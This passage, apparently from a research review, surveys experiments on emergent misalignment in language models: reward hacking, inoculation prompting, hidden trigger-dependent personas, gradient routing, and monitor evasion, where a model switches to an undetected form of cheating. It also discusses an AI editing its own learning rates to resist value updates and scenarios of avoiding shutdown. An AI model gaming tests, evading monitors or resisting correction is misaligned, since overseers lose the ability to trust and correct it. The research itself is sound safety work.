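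Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether models could still learn the useful part of the data. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on programming answers that passed the one visible test by writing the expected output into the code. When the training prompts asked for code that would pass this test and fail on other inputs, the model later wrote more correct programs and hacked less than a model trained without such instructions. Two of the four instructions left it better at programming than before fine-tuning, even though every training example was a hack. Unrelated instructions, such as not writing code in C#, worked much worse. The method also reduced false agreement with users, harassing replies and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews.

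In four of five cases, the instructions that most strongly brought out the bad behaviour before training also tended to protect best, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The exception was the Qwen model, which never hacked in response to any of the instructions, yet they still protected it. Surprise is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

The method can also fail in ways that are hard to foresee. For the false-agreement problem, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct worked well, but telling it to "respond" that way worked much worse. In preliminary runs, longer training seemed to weaken the protection, perhaps because it overrode the model's original understanding of the instruction. Two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when asked.

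### Rewards for the model's own cheating

Both teams supplied the training examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own examples with the instruction present, so the instruction can make bad behaviour more common during training. An instruction that permits cheating may therefore lead to more cheating while preventing that cheating from changing the model's other behaviour.

In Anthropic's reward-hacking study, as Dubiński and colleagues report, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable cut the broader misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. The instruction was present both when the model wrote its answers and when it trained on them. When the researchers instead added the instruction to existing answers and fine-tuned on the result, misalignment remained, especially in tasks that take many steps. The cheating was the same in both versions, but in the second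 the instruction had not influenced it.

Jose and Stastny confirmed the main result on Llama-3.3-70B. Models trained with an instruction that counted reward hacking as aligned behaviour still learned to cheat, but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that never cheated. They note that the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in its experiments on other models.

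Results are also mixed on whether models stop cheating when the training instruction is removed. Khalifa and colleagues found that two small Qwen models exploited their puzzle's test nearly every time with the training instruction and almost never without it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports much weaker protection on coding tasks. Inoculated models cheated between 23 and 45 percent of the time under four evaluation instructions, with large variation between runs. A model that was not inoculated cheated 49.8 percent of the time under the instruction that matched its training.

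Despite this, Anthropic has used the method in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup safeguard for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026).

### Where the misbehaviour goes

In the storeroom table, the request made much of the learned behaviour depend on the instruction. Experiments on language models show the same effect, and many instructions other than the original can bring the behaviour back.

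Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while instructing it to be malicious and evil. The resulting models behaved well with no instruction, but gave misaligned answers at substantial rates when told to be truth-seeking, or direct and honest. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

A stranger case uses 90 personal facts, such as a favourite composer, that are each harmless but together match Adolf Hitler's biography. Models fine-tuned on these facts, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples, call themselves Hitler about 31 percent of the time when a question uses the facts' unusual format. The persona therefore comes entirely from what the models had already learned about Hitler. Dubiński and colleagues added the training instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In most training runs, the models then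 called themselves Hitler nearly every time the instruction was present and almost never when it was absent. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back, though the rates varied greatly between runs. A differently worded training instruction worked better, and only close variants of it brought the persona back.

In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who worked on these experiments, said that a generally malicious assistant fits the insecure code better than one that is malicious only when writing Python, because few people in human writing are malicious in such a narrow way. An innocent explanation for the code gives the model another way to fit the examples.

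Training a model on its own output instead of another model's can make it somewhat safer. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for them. When another model had written the answers, 21.6 percent of GPT-4.1's later answers to the standard questions were misaligned if the training instruction was repeated. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the figure was 11.6 percent, and similar or opposite instructions had no effect. Training on their own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

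Africa and Holmes tried to make the trigger something users can't supply. They fine-tuned three open models on bad advice about sports, money and medicine, with an inoculation prompt and some clean examples mixed in. Adding the English prompt back made 12 to 32 percent of answers misaligned in most of the informative comparisons. They then replaced the English prompt with a new token, which they had taught the frozen model to associate with bad advice, and deleted the token before use. The rate was then at most 8 percent. They conclude from the models' activations and from control tokens that training had hidden the behaviour behind an input users can't supply, but had not removed it.

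An inoculated agent is therefore in the position the avoidance argument describes. It has good dispositions in most situations and bad ones in a few, so it behaves well only if it avoids those few. But it would have little idea which situations to avoid, since even an instruction to be honest can bring out the bad dispositions.

### Could an agent supply its own explanation?

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the explanation into the prompt. An agent could protect itself this way only if its own understanding of an event had the same effect. Jose and Stastny ran the closest test of this. They generated about 56,000 documents describing reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws, and trained Llama-3.3-70B on them before any reinforcement learning.

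The model seemed to accept the idea. It spoke well of reward hacking, held to this view in debate, and judged its own cheating more favourably than the original model did. After it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores in four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, all higher than those of the cheating models that had never seen the documents. An inoculation prompt still protected it, though one version was unreliable.

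In a second experiment, the researchers used documents linking reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine whether an act is right. Llama did not already associate the two. After learning to cheat, the model that had read these documents gave consequentialist answers to moral questions much more often. Learning to cheat without reading them had made little difference. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents on this scale can add a new association but can't break an old one, such as the one between cheating and bad character. Dubiński and colleagues suggest something similar about prompts, which seem to protect less when the behaviour is more strongly associated with evil.

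The result counts against the simple hope that an agent would be safe from its training if it understood that training correctly. One possible reason is that a belief the model can state when asked may not be active while it writes a cheating program, whereas text in the prompt is part of the input at every step. The researchers did not test that explanation. They also studied only one model and one kind of task, and used add-on training rather than training all the weights.

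Written reasoning is more promising because the model produces it and it is in the text when the model acts. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong trivia answers from Qwen3-32B, which had been told to answer wrongly as a kind of game and had reasoned before answering. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was later given the training instruction, 3.1 percent of its answers were misaligned if the training data had included the reasoning, and 6.3 percent if the reasoning had been removed. In an earlier experiment without any reasoning, the figure was 18.4 percent. But the reasoning was written by another model and restated an explanation that the researchers had already given. None of these studies tested whether an innocent explanation limits the spread when a model arrives at it by itself.

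A model that isn't given an explanation for its behaviour may come to see itself as bad, as o3-mini did when it called itself a "bad boy" while being rewarded for wrong advice. If a model's interpretation of its own behaviour shapes what it learns, seeing itself this way should make the effects of training worse.

Turner's version requires more than an explanation, because the imagined event has to be false. This is open to his reader's objection, since a cleaning robot that imagines rescuing a puppy isn't attending to where the trash can is. Language models have a further problem, because their training commonly gives the finished answer one score and applies it to every token. Training would then reinforce a kind thought at the end, but it would also reinforce the steps that carried out the cheat.

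An accurate explanation avoids this problem. If a programming test is wrong and the user only wants it to pass, the agent can say so in its reasoning and stay aware of its task. This helps only when an innocent explanation is true. An agent rewarded for giving real patients bad medical advice has no such explanation, and if it invented an excuse each time, it would lose a reason to stop.

Turner gave an example in which innocent explanations cause value drift. Alice, an atheist, is dating Rick, who is religious. She wants to please him, but her other values would resist a plan to convert for his sake. Instead, she tells herself that going to church is respectful and interesting, and that she can leave if she notices herself being persuaded. Each visit brings a reward that strengthens a religious value, and eventually she converts. Some readers doubted that one part of Alice could hide a plan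 from the rest of her, and one thought she had no plan and just took a series of small steps that each seemed acceptable. On either account, her explanations led her to go to church, so they did not protect her values.

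## Can the change be confined or refused?

An innocent explanation protects an agent's values only some of the time. More reliable protection would either confine the effects of weight updates to the situations that produced them or reject the updates. Researchers have done both, at least on a small scale, but their methods require control over the training data, the training objective or the weights. An agent that only chooses which situations to enter controls none of these.

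### Learning a behaviour only in its place

A network can behave differently in different situations even though it uses the same weights throughout. A chat model can answer French questions in French and English questions in English, and a network can likewise learn a bad habit that depends on a condition. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for other dishes with ordinary ingredients. The model then gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions and did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. When the researchers gave the same questions a nautical setting, the model gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3 percent of the time to a user who wanted quick money in the maritime industry.

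The storeroom example shows why the other recipes mattered. Training in the storeroom, A = (1, 1), also changed the agent's behaviour in B = (0, 1), an unchecked place it avoids. Suppose training now includes C, another unchecked room with the same features as B, and holds the agent's behaviour there at its starting value. As before, training continues until the shortcut's score in the storeroom reaches +2.

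| | Training on A alone | Training on A, with C held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights, from (0, −2) | (2, 0) | (4, −2) |
| Shortcut in the storeroom | 88% | 88% |
| Shortcut in B | 50% | 12% |
| Shortcut in a place that half resembles the storeroom, (0.5, 1) | 73% | 50% |
| Distance the weights moved | 2.8 | 4.0 |

With C held fixed, the agent can learn the shortcut only by attaching it to the storeroom's own feature, so its behaviour in B doesn't change. Its behaviour still changes in situations that partly resemble the storeroom, such as the question about the fishing trip.

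This is the strongest answer to the objection from shared weights, and it even makes avoidance useful. If the damage stays in contexts that resemble the storeroom, an agent that knows this can keep away from them. But C, a room the agent did enter, held the shared weight in place, so an agent that stayed out of every unchecked room would not have had that protection.

The condition a model learns can also be one that nobody would guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When it was instructed to write its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25 percent, and it was 22 percent for a model trained on a mixture with only 20 percent insecure code. Training on up to 10,000 helpful conversations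 after the insecure code didn't remove the effect either. Other experiments in which mixing in good data seemed to protect the model may have missed some misalignment, because they mostly asked ordinary questions.

### Why ordinary training finds the general solution

The table also suggests why confinement takes effort, since the confined solution gives the same behaviour in the storeroom but moves the weights further. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of solution in language models fine-tuned on harmful data. Besides the shared direction for general misalignment, it reports a narrow solution, in which the model learns the harmful task without becoming misaligned elsewhere.

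To reach it, they added a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. For one situation it is

KL = Σa p(a) · log( p(a) / p₀(a) )

where p₀ is the original model's probability for each action and p is the current one. If the probability of the shortcut goes from 12 to 17 percent, the divergence is about 0.01. If it goes from 12 to 50 percent, the divergence is about 0.43, so the penalty tolerates small changes and resists large ones.

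The general solution had a lower loss, the quantity that training reduces, and held up better when the researchers perturbed it. It also had more influence on the model's predictions on the kind of text the model originally learned from. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, report from the same work that it needs smaller changes to the weights. Training aimed only at reducing the loss will therefore tend to find it. It doesn't always, though, since Drake and Eberstadt got almost no broad misalignment from insecure code when they trained all of a model's weights.

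The narrow solution is also easy to lose. Kaczér and colleagues report that misalignment becomes general again after a little training without the penalty. The effect is milder in the linear model. If training stops holding C fixed and raises the storeroom score by another 2 points, the probability of the shortcut in B rises from 12 to 27 percent. Whoever runs the training has to keep the penalty on for as long as the agent learns from the bad examples.

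### The price of defences during training

Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, then measured how often it gave misaligned answers to general questions and how often it gave bad answers in the field it had trained on. A defence that confines the change to that field should lower the first rate without changing the second. The table shows their results averaged over the four training sets.

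| Defence | Misaligned answers, general questions (%) | Bad answers in the trained field (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| Penalty on changes in activations | 18.8 | 36.0 |
| Steering towards an "evil" direction during training | 0.8 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 |
| Adding 5% random harmless examples | 2.2 | 35.5 |
| Adding 5% selected harmless examples | 1.0 | 36.3 |

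The KL penalty worked partly by stopping the model from learning, because the researchers applied it to the same examples the model was training on. On an artificial task in which arithmetic symbols swapped meanings, the model got 30 to 38 percent of answers right after ordinary fine-tuning and 0 or 1 percent after fine-tuning with the penalty. The penalty did not hurt performance on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese.

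Steering during training reduces the pressure to build the unwanted direction into the weights, and the developers stop steering afterwards. In a reinforcement learning test on school mathematics, ordinary training raised a small model's accuracy from 66 to 91 percent. With steering at the strength used in the table, accuracy fell to 38 percent. The other defences did little or no damage to accuracy, but the test measured only whether the model could learn the mathematics, and no one tried to misalign it.

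Adding selected examples did best overall. The researchers chose harmless question-and-answer pairs to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did. The method worked on insecure code even though none of those misaligned models had trained on code. But it requires having those models, and each figure comes from a single run. The general questions were also the standard ones in three formats, so the low rates of misalignment don't rule out the hidden misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found after similar mixing.

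Defences can also backfire, so an agent or developer who picks one by its reputation could do worse than by using none. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* tested several defences on models fine-tuned with harmless data. After medical fine-tuning with no defence, 14 percent of attacks got the model to do something harmful. With a defence called Vaccine, 99 percent did. Vaccine perturbs the model's internal representations during training, but these perturbations point the wrong way when the data contain no harmful examples. The paper's own defence combines a KL penalty with a penalty on changes in the most vulnerable layers. It kept the attack success rate between 2 and 4 percent in three fields, compared with 4.5 percent before any fine-tuning, and slightly improved the model's programming.

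### Stopping before the change spreads

If a model learns the task before the misalignment appears, training could stop in between. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for such a gap in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights, once on insecure code and once on secure code, and saved copies every few steps. Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences about subjects such as power, violence and the law. They counted a model as misaligned if its completions were significantly worse than those of the version trained on secure code.

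Only two of the models became misaligned in both of their training runs. Seven runs across all the models produced misalignment, and each had an earlier copy with no measurable misalignment. In five of the runs that copy had learned at least 90 percent of the skill, and in the other two it had learned 75 and 87 percent. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had 93 percent of the skill by step 8 of 40, and its alignment fell sharply after that. OpenAI's service doesn't let customers save copies during training, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the learning rate to 3 percent of the default. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98 percent of the skill.

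There was no such gap with bad medical advice. Training on it misaligned all 12 models, on average when they had learned about 39 percent of the task, and every copy with 90 percent of the skill was misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein think this is because advice that endangers patients is closely related to the test's questions about harm. The overlap formula also predicts that the larger the overlap, the less a model can learn in one area before it changes in the other, so early stopping works best where spillover is weakest.

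A copy is judged safe because it passed a particular test. That test could miss a shift too small to reach statistical significance, or one that appears only with a cue the test lacked. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, but the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its secure-code counterpart.

An agent could imitate early stopping by leaving a situation after a few visits. But it wouldn't have the saved copies, the secure-code twin or the 240 test sentences, so it couldn't tell when to leave. There may also be no good time to leave, since nearly all the misalignment in Jose and Stastny's cheating Llama appeared while it was learning to cheat.

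### Putting the lesson in weights that can be deleted

An update from one situation can affect behaviour in another only through the weights it changes. Gradient routing uses this to isolate chosen examples by setting their gradient to zero everywhere except in one group of weights, which the developer deletes after training. The examples never directly update the remaining weights, but they can still affect them indirectly, because those weights were trained alongside the deleted group and may have come to depend on it.

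Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler, Alex Turner and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*. In one experiment, an agent on a small grid could walk to a diamond, which its designers wanted, or to a ghost, which they did not. The designers could see which one it had reached only on some squares, and the agent could tell which squares those were. Ordinary training punished the agent for reaching a ghost on those squares, and it learned to avoid ghosts there and go to nearby ghosts elsewhere.

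The researchers then gave the network two modules, one for diamonds and one for ghosts. When they could see the outcome, they updated only the matching module; otherwise, the whole network learned as usual. After training, they used the diamond module alone. With oversight of 5 percent of squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much oversight.

Routing some of the examples also drew in related learning from others. When the researchers routed only the word "California" to one position in a language model's activations, that position came to represent words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" as well. They suggest that once a group of weights handles part of a topic, it reduces the errors on the rest, so the network learns less of the topic elsewhere. Here a shared representation helps with confinement, because it pulls related learning into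 the part that developers will delete.

In an experiment on removing knowledge from a small language model, the model got worse on the data it was meant to keep, in proportion to how much data the researchers had routed. Results depended heavily on the choice of weights and data, and the method works only if the network can still function without the deleted part.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), again including Turner, applied the idea to reward hacking in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, using the same arithmetic puzzle as Khalifa and colleagues. Their model, Qwen3-8B, could cheat by replacing the test, removing one of its rules or changing the problem. Their monitor detected only the first kind of cheating. When they took reward away from the attempts it flagged, the model stopped replacing the test and learned to remove the rule instead, which it did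 on about 26 percent of problems without being detected.

For routing, the researchers added two sets of new neurons to the network. Attempts the monitor flagged changed only one set, and all other attempts changed both. The monitor never affected the reward, so the model gained no reward by evading it. During training, the model replaced the test on up to 38 percent of problems. After the researchers deleted the set that flagged attempts had changed, cheating of every kind was close to zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When they added and deleted the same neurons without routing, the model still cheated about 22 percent of the time.

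The method needs a monitor that catches at least some of the cheating, and a second set of tasks with no loopholes, on which the network trains without the removable neurons. The researchers used programming problems for the second set. In six toy environments, the monitor also had to penalize the final version of the model to maintain its performance on the intended task. Developers do all of this from outside, and the model in the experiment was free to cheat.

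### Refusing an update

The agents in all these methods have no say in what they learn, unlike Turner's diamond robot, which tested updates on a copy of itself before accepting them. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a working version of this kind of check for small agents. It wraps Q-learning and a related method for robot control, both of which learn from stored past experiences.

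The agent has a reward model, which predicts the reward for an action, and the usual estimate of future reward, Q. When a new experience brings a reward that the reward model did not expect, the wrapper makes two copies of the agent. One trains for a while on the old experiences and the other trains on the old ones plus the new one. The wrapper then runs both copies forward for n steps and scores each run with the agent's present estimates:

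score = Σt γ^t · R̂(s_t, a_t) + γ^n · Q(s_n, a_n)

The sum runs over the n steps, R̂ is the reward model, and γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. If the copy with the new experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience without learning from it.

In one test, an agent had to move a box upward, but a faulty cell gave a bonus reward of 5 each time the agent returned to it. An ordinary agent learned to keep returning, which pushed the box down. The agent with the wrapper predicted that learning from the bonus would make it push the box down, scored that future poorly, and kept moving the box up. In four grid worlds and three simulated robots, such agents did about as well as agents trained on the true objective, which the wrapper had no access to. The agent with the wrapper reasons like the raspberry agent, except that it can visit the blueberry and then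 refuse to learn from the reward.

Training a single step ahead did not work as a check, because the agent's behaviour changes only after its value estimate favours the hack, and by then the judge has changed too. Punishing the agent for suspicious experiences worked less well than discarding them. The punishments discouraged the copies from hacking, so the forecasts no longer showed which experiences were dangerous.

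Each check requires extra training, and for the simulated robots the whole process took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual. The agent also has to start with experience that contains no hacking. Without any, it hacked just as the ordinary agent did, and in the box world it took 300 steps of such training before every run was safe. If the agent already values the flawed behaviour, the wrapper will preserve the flaw. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to keep collecting boosts instead of following the track. If an agent had already learned to value boosts, the wrapper would not stop it from collecting more.

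They also prove that if the agent's score for a policy is never more than ε away from the true value, the wrapper never accepts an experience that lowers true performance by more than 2ε, compared with training without that experience. The guarantee covers one experience at a time, so it puts no useful limit on the total loss from thousands of accepted experiences.

The method is weakest against the main problem with shared weights, which is that learning in one situation can change behaviour in another. To save time, the wrapper checks only experiences with a surprising reward, but ordinary experiences with expected rewards also cause spillover. (In the box world, checking every experience worked about equally well and took longer.) The score also depends on what the copies do when they run forward from their usual starting points. If an update changes how the agent would behave in a place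 that neither copy enters, that change won't make their scores differ. The wrapper therefore protects the agent's behaviour on its usual paths, but how it would behave in situations it avoids could drift without any check failing.

The agent's own estimates determine which updates it accepts, but the designers wrote the check, chose the clean starting experience and set the threshold for surprise. An agent with the same values but no wrapper could not decline an update.

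### Freezing desires while learning goes on

Steven Byrnes later discussed deliberate avoidance as one of several ways to limit changes in an agent's values in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He considers a future AI that learns somewhat as he thinks brains do. One algorithm learns how the world works, and a separate one updates desires from reward. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes beliefs, while finding a new activity pleasant creates a desire to repeat it. The more the second algorithm runs, the more closely the desires fit the reward function, including its mistakes. So he asks whether someone could switch off or limit the second algorithm while the first keeps running.

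Byrnes thinks switching off learning at a set time is too crude. It would help only if the AI learned what its designers want before it learned the flaws in the reward, and he doubts this is the usual order. "Don't get caught misleading people" is hardly more complicated than "don't mislead people", because both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects an AI to learn the "don't get caught" rule first, since getting caught immediately affects how people react.

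He prefers more selective limits. Designers could install a strong desire and prevent any other from rivalling it, or let some desires update only under certain conditions, as he thinks human compassion does. On his account, the brain learns what matters in dealing with people only when they are physically present, and applies the lesson when they are absent without unlearning it. That would explain why most people don't gradually learn to cheat friends who aren't in the room. One reader doubted that instincts play so large a part, and pointed out that for most of history people lived beside slaves without much compassion for them.

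Besides avoiding situations, the AI might limit the updates by breaking into its own code and changing its learning rates. Byrnes regards a wish to prevent such updates as a strong default for a capable AI, but not inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their desires as they get older. An AI that can edit its learning rates has taken over its developers' controls and no longer needs to avoid situations to protect its values.

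All of this assumes that desires are separate enough from beliefs to be frozen on their own. Byrnes expects them to be separate in the AI he has in mind, but notes that another researcher, John Wentworth, expects a single learned structure that contains both. In today's language models, the same weights store facts, skills and inclinations, so there is no learning rate for desires alone. Gradient routing is an attempt to create such a division, and in the experiments this required adding new neurons.

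Freezing an AI's desires creates two problems, according to Byrnes. The minor one is that its final desires would depend on what it happened to learn before the freeze, which makes the outcome harder to predict than if the AI simply pursued reward. The major one is that desires refer to concepts, and concepts change as the AI learns. He compares a motive built on a concept such as "human flourishing" to a building on "shifting sand".

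A freeze might also protect very little, because the small network with one hidden unit could learn the shortcut just by changing how it classified a situation. Similarly, a cleaning robot with a frozen desire for tidy rooms could keep the desire but come to count different rooms as tidy.

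## Can the same spread protect values?

The overlap formula implies that if rewards in one situation can weaken an agent's good dispositions in situations it avoids, other rewards can strengthen them there. An agent that chooses where to go could seek out situations where acting on its values earns reward. This would strengthen the shared features behind those values, including in situations it never visits. If the agent's behaviour were stored in a lookup table instead, it would gain nothing outside the situations it entered.

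Suppose the scoring rule in the storeroom now gives a reward of 1 for the proper action and nothing for the shortcut. After about 50 rewarded tasks, the probability of the shortcut falls from 12 to 2 percent in the storeroom and from 12 to 5 percent in B, the unchecked place the agent has never entered. Progress then slows, as it does with any well-practised action. After another 350 rewarded tasks, the probability is 0.2 percent in the storeroom and 2 percent in B.

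The benefit reaches B only through the feature the two places share. Doing proper work in rooms where somebody is checking would not change the weight for "nobody is checking", however often the agent did it.

### Repairing a misaligned model

Experiments that repair misaligned models give the most direct evidence that the effects of good training spread. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then fine-tuned one copy on secure code and another on accurate health advice, which is unrelated to programming. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers after different numbers of training steps, with four examples per step.

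| Steps | Secure code | Correct health advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| 5 | 15.0 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 35 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The last 0.1 percent was a single ambiguous answer. (The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another; 35 steps of four make 140.)

Training on health advice therefore repaired damage caused by training on insecure code, though less completely than the table suggests. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became rarer, but some kinds were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in an unrelated field mainly suppresses the spread of the bad lesson, while training in the same field does more to reverse the lesson itself.

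It took 6,000 examples to misalign the model and fewer than 200 to repair it. The repair returned the model to dispositions it had acquired through far more training than either fine-tuning run, so the difference doesn't show that good conduct spreads more easily, or that so few examples could give a model good values it had never had.

After Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned GPT-4o models on 10,000 helpful conversations, the rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions fell to about 0.1 percent. When an instruction asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 0.41 percent, compared with zero for the original model, and nearly all of these misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. The remaining misalignment is small, but it is more common in the context that most resembles the training that caused it.

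### Narrow lessons in good conduct

A stricter test starts with a model that has never behaved well. In his interview with Qureshi, Evans said he would expect a misaligned model trained on a small set of very ethical behaviour in one narrow field to become more ethical in other areas too, though he was not reporting a result.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They trained Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, to follow instructions but gave it no safety training. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 92.1 percent of 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

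Next, they fine-tuned copies of the model on 500 helpful answers and 500 good answers to harmful requests. A larger model produced the good answers by criticizing and rewriting harmful ones according to a short written constitution. The researchers wrote four constitutions. Three set out ethical theories: consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; deontology, which judges them by duties and rules; and virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. The fourth describes an agent that defers to humans.

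The harmful requests covered many subjects in the broad version, and only harassment or only illegal acts in the narrow versions. The researchers also removed all requests about chemical and biological weapons and similar hazards from the harassment set, and all requests about misinformation from the illegal-acts set, so that they could test each model on a subject it had never practised refusing. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

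| Constitution | Broad training, all requests | Harassment only, all requests | Harassment only, chemical and biological requests | Illegal acts only, all requests | Illegal acts only, misinformation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 92.1 | 92.1 | 97.6 | 92.1 | 90.7 |
| Virtue | 4.4 | 22.0 | 44.3 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 31.9 | 13.3 | 24.4 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 36.7 | 10.2 | 15.2 |
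| Deferential | 15.8 | 35.8 | 44.3 | 19.4 | 28.9 |

Practice in refusing to help with harassment cut harmful answers about chemical and biological hazards by more than half, although the model had seen no examples on that subject. We can estimate how much of the lesson spread by using the two-action model to convert each rate of harmful answers into a score. The score for chemical and biological hazards moved 0.6 to 1.2 times as far as the score for harassment, or about 0.8 times on average. This estimate is rough, because each rate averages over many different requests and the harassment test had only 21.

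Broad training worked better than narrow training under every constitution, with the same number of examples in each set. This is what the example of the hundred rooms would lead us to expect, since varied lessons consistently reinforce only the features they share. Nadaf found a similar effect with bad data, where spreading a fixed amount over more fields increased broad misalignment. An agent hoping to strengthen its values would do better with varied good experiences than with many repetitions of one.

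These tests count a refusal as a safe answer, so alone they can't distinguish a better character from a general habit of refusing. Del Pinal and colleagues therefore also asked the models whether they endorsed 360 statements about ethics. Models trained on the consequentialist, deontological and virtue constitutions mostly favoured the matching outlook, even after narrow training, while the deferential models did so less clearly. Training on the constitutions had apparently taught the models some of the reasons for refusing.

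### Stories about well-behaved AI

An agent's values also depend on what it learned before anyone rewarded it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 500 billion tokens of text. For some versions, they added about 1 percent more text describing AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios, where the bad action would help an AI gain resources, avoid shutdown or protect its goals. They had written stories to match only some of the scenarios, to test whether the effect would spread to the rest.

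| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios with matching stories | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

This is the closest thing to a matched comparison of good and bad lessons, and the good stories had by far the larger effect. Their effect also spread to scenarios the stories didn't cover, while the effect of the bad stories did not. One reason may be that ordinary web text already contains many stories of dangerous AI, so adding more changes little. The bad stories had a stronger effect when the researchers added them only near the end of pretraining, and some of that increase remained after the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

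The good effect also survived that later training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the finished model that had been trained on good stories chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary one. Its scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points on average. But the models were small, the researchers trained each version only once, and picking one of two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task.

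In one of the researchers' scenarios, the model designs its successor. They counted giving the successor the developers' goals as good conduct, even though the model's own preferences may not survive. A model that learned this lesson thoroughly would be less inclined to protect whatever values it had.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports a more discouraging result. Midtraining means training on extra documents after the main body of text and before the model learns to act as an assistant. In this experiment, an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, trained on 190 million tokens about a charter of principles, then on examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit always led to the same action. If the documents had given it the intended motive, it should have followed the charter when the two conflicted. The model did not generalize this way, although it still named the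 charter's motives when asked about its own. The documents helped when the training also included direct examples of the behaviour, but were less effective when they only described it.

### Wanting to help or refusing to harm

Turner has argued that a value for something strengthens itself in a way that a prohibition can't. His example is a baby that learns to drink juice when the juice is in front of it, then to turn towards juice nearby, and later to cross a room to get juice. Each success extends the value to an earlier step, until the child can make plans around juice.

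Suppose instead that developers penalize an AI whenever it kills someone, and it learns not to kill. When it could kill but doesn't, the prohibition may grow slightly stronger. But obeying it doesn't lead the AI to new situations where the prohibition will matter again. Turner expects the prohibition to remain crude and to have little influence on what kind of agent the AI tries to become. The AI could then get around it while pursuing its other values. For example, an AI that wants paperclips might favour plans that kill people without bringing the killing to its attention, so the prohibition is never triggered. Turner therefore recommends training an AI to want to protect and help people. He offered all this as guesses and intuitions.

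If he is right, avoidance has a weakness of its own, because a resolution to stay out of a maze is also a prohibition.

One commenter doubted that the difference comes from wanting something versus forbidding it. If it were very easy to kill people by accident, keeping everyone alive would take skill, and the prohibition on killing could become as sophisticated as the desire for juice. Avoiding mouldy food already takes several steps, such as throwing out what has gone off, buying fresh ingredients and cooking them. On this view, juice has an advantage because it is scarce and a child can keep getting better at finding it. Turner agreed that the prohibition could become more sophisticated but felt there was still an important difference, which he couldn't quite put into words.

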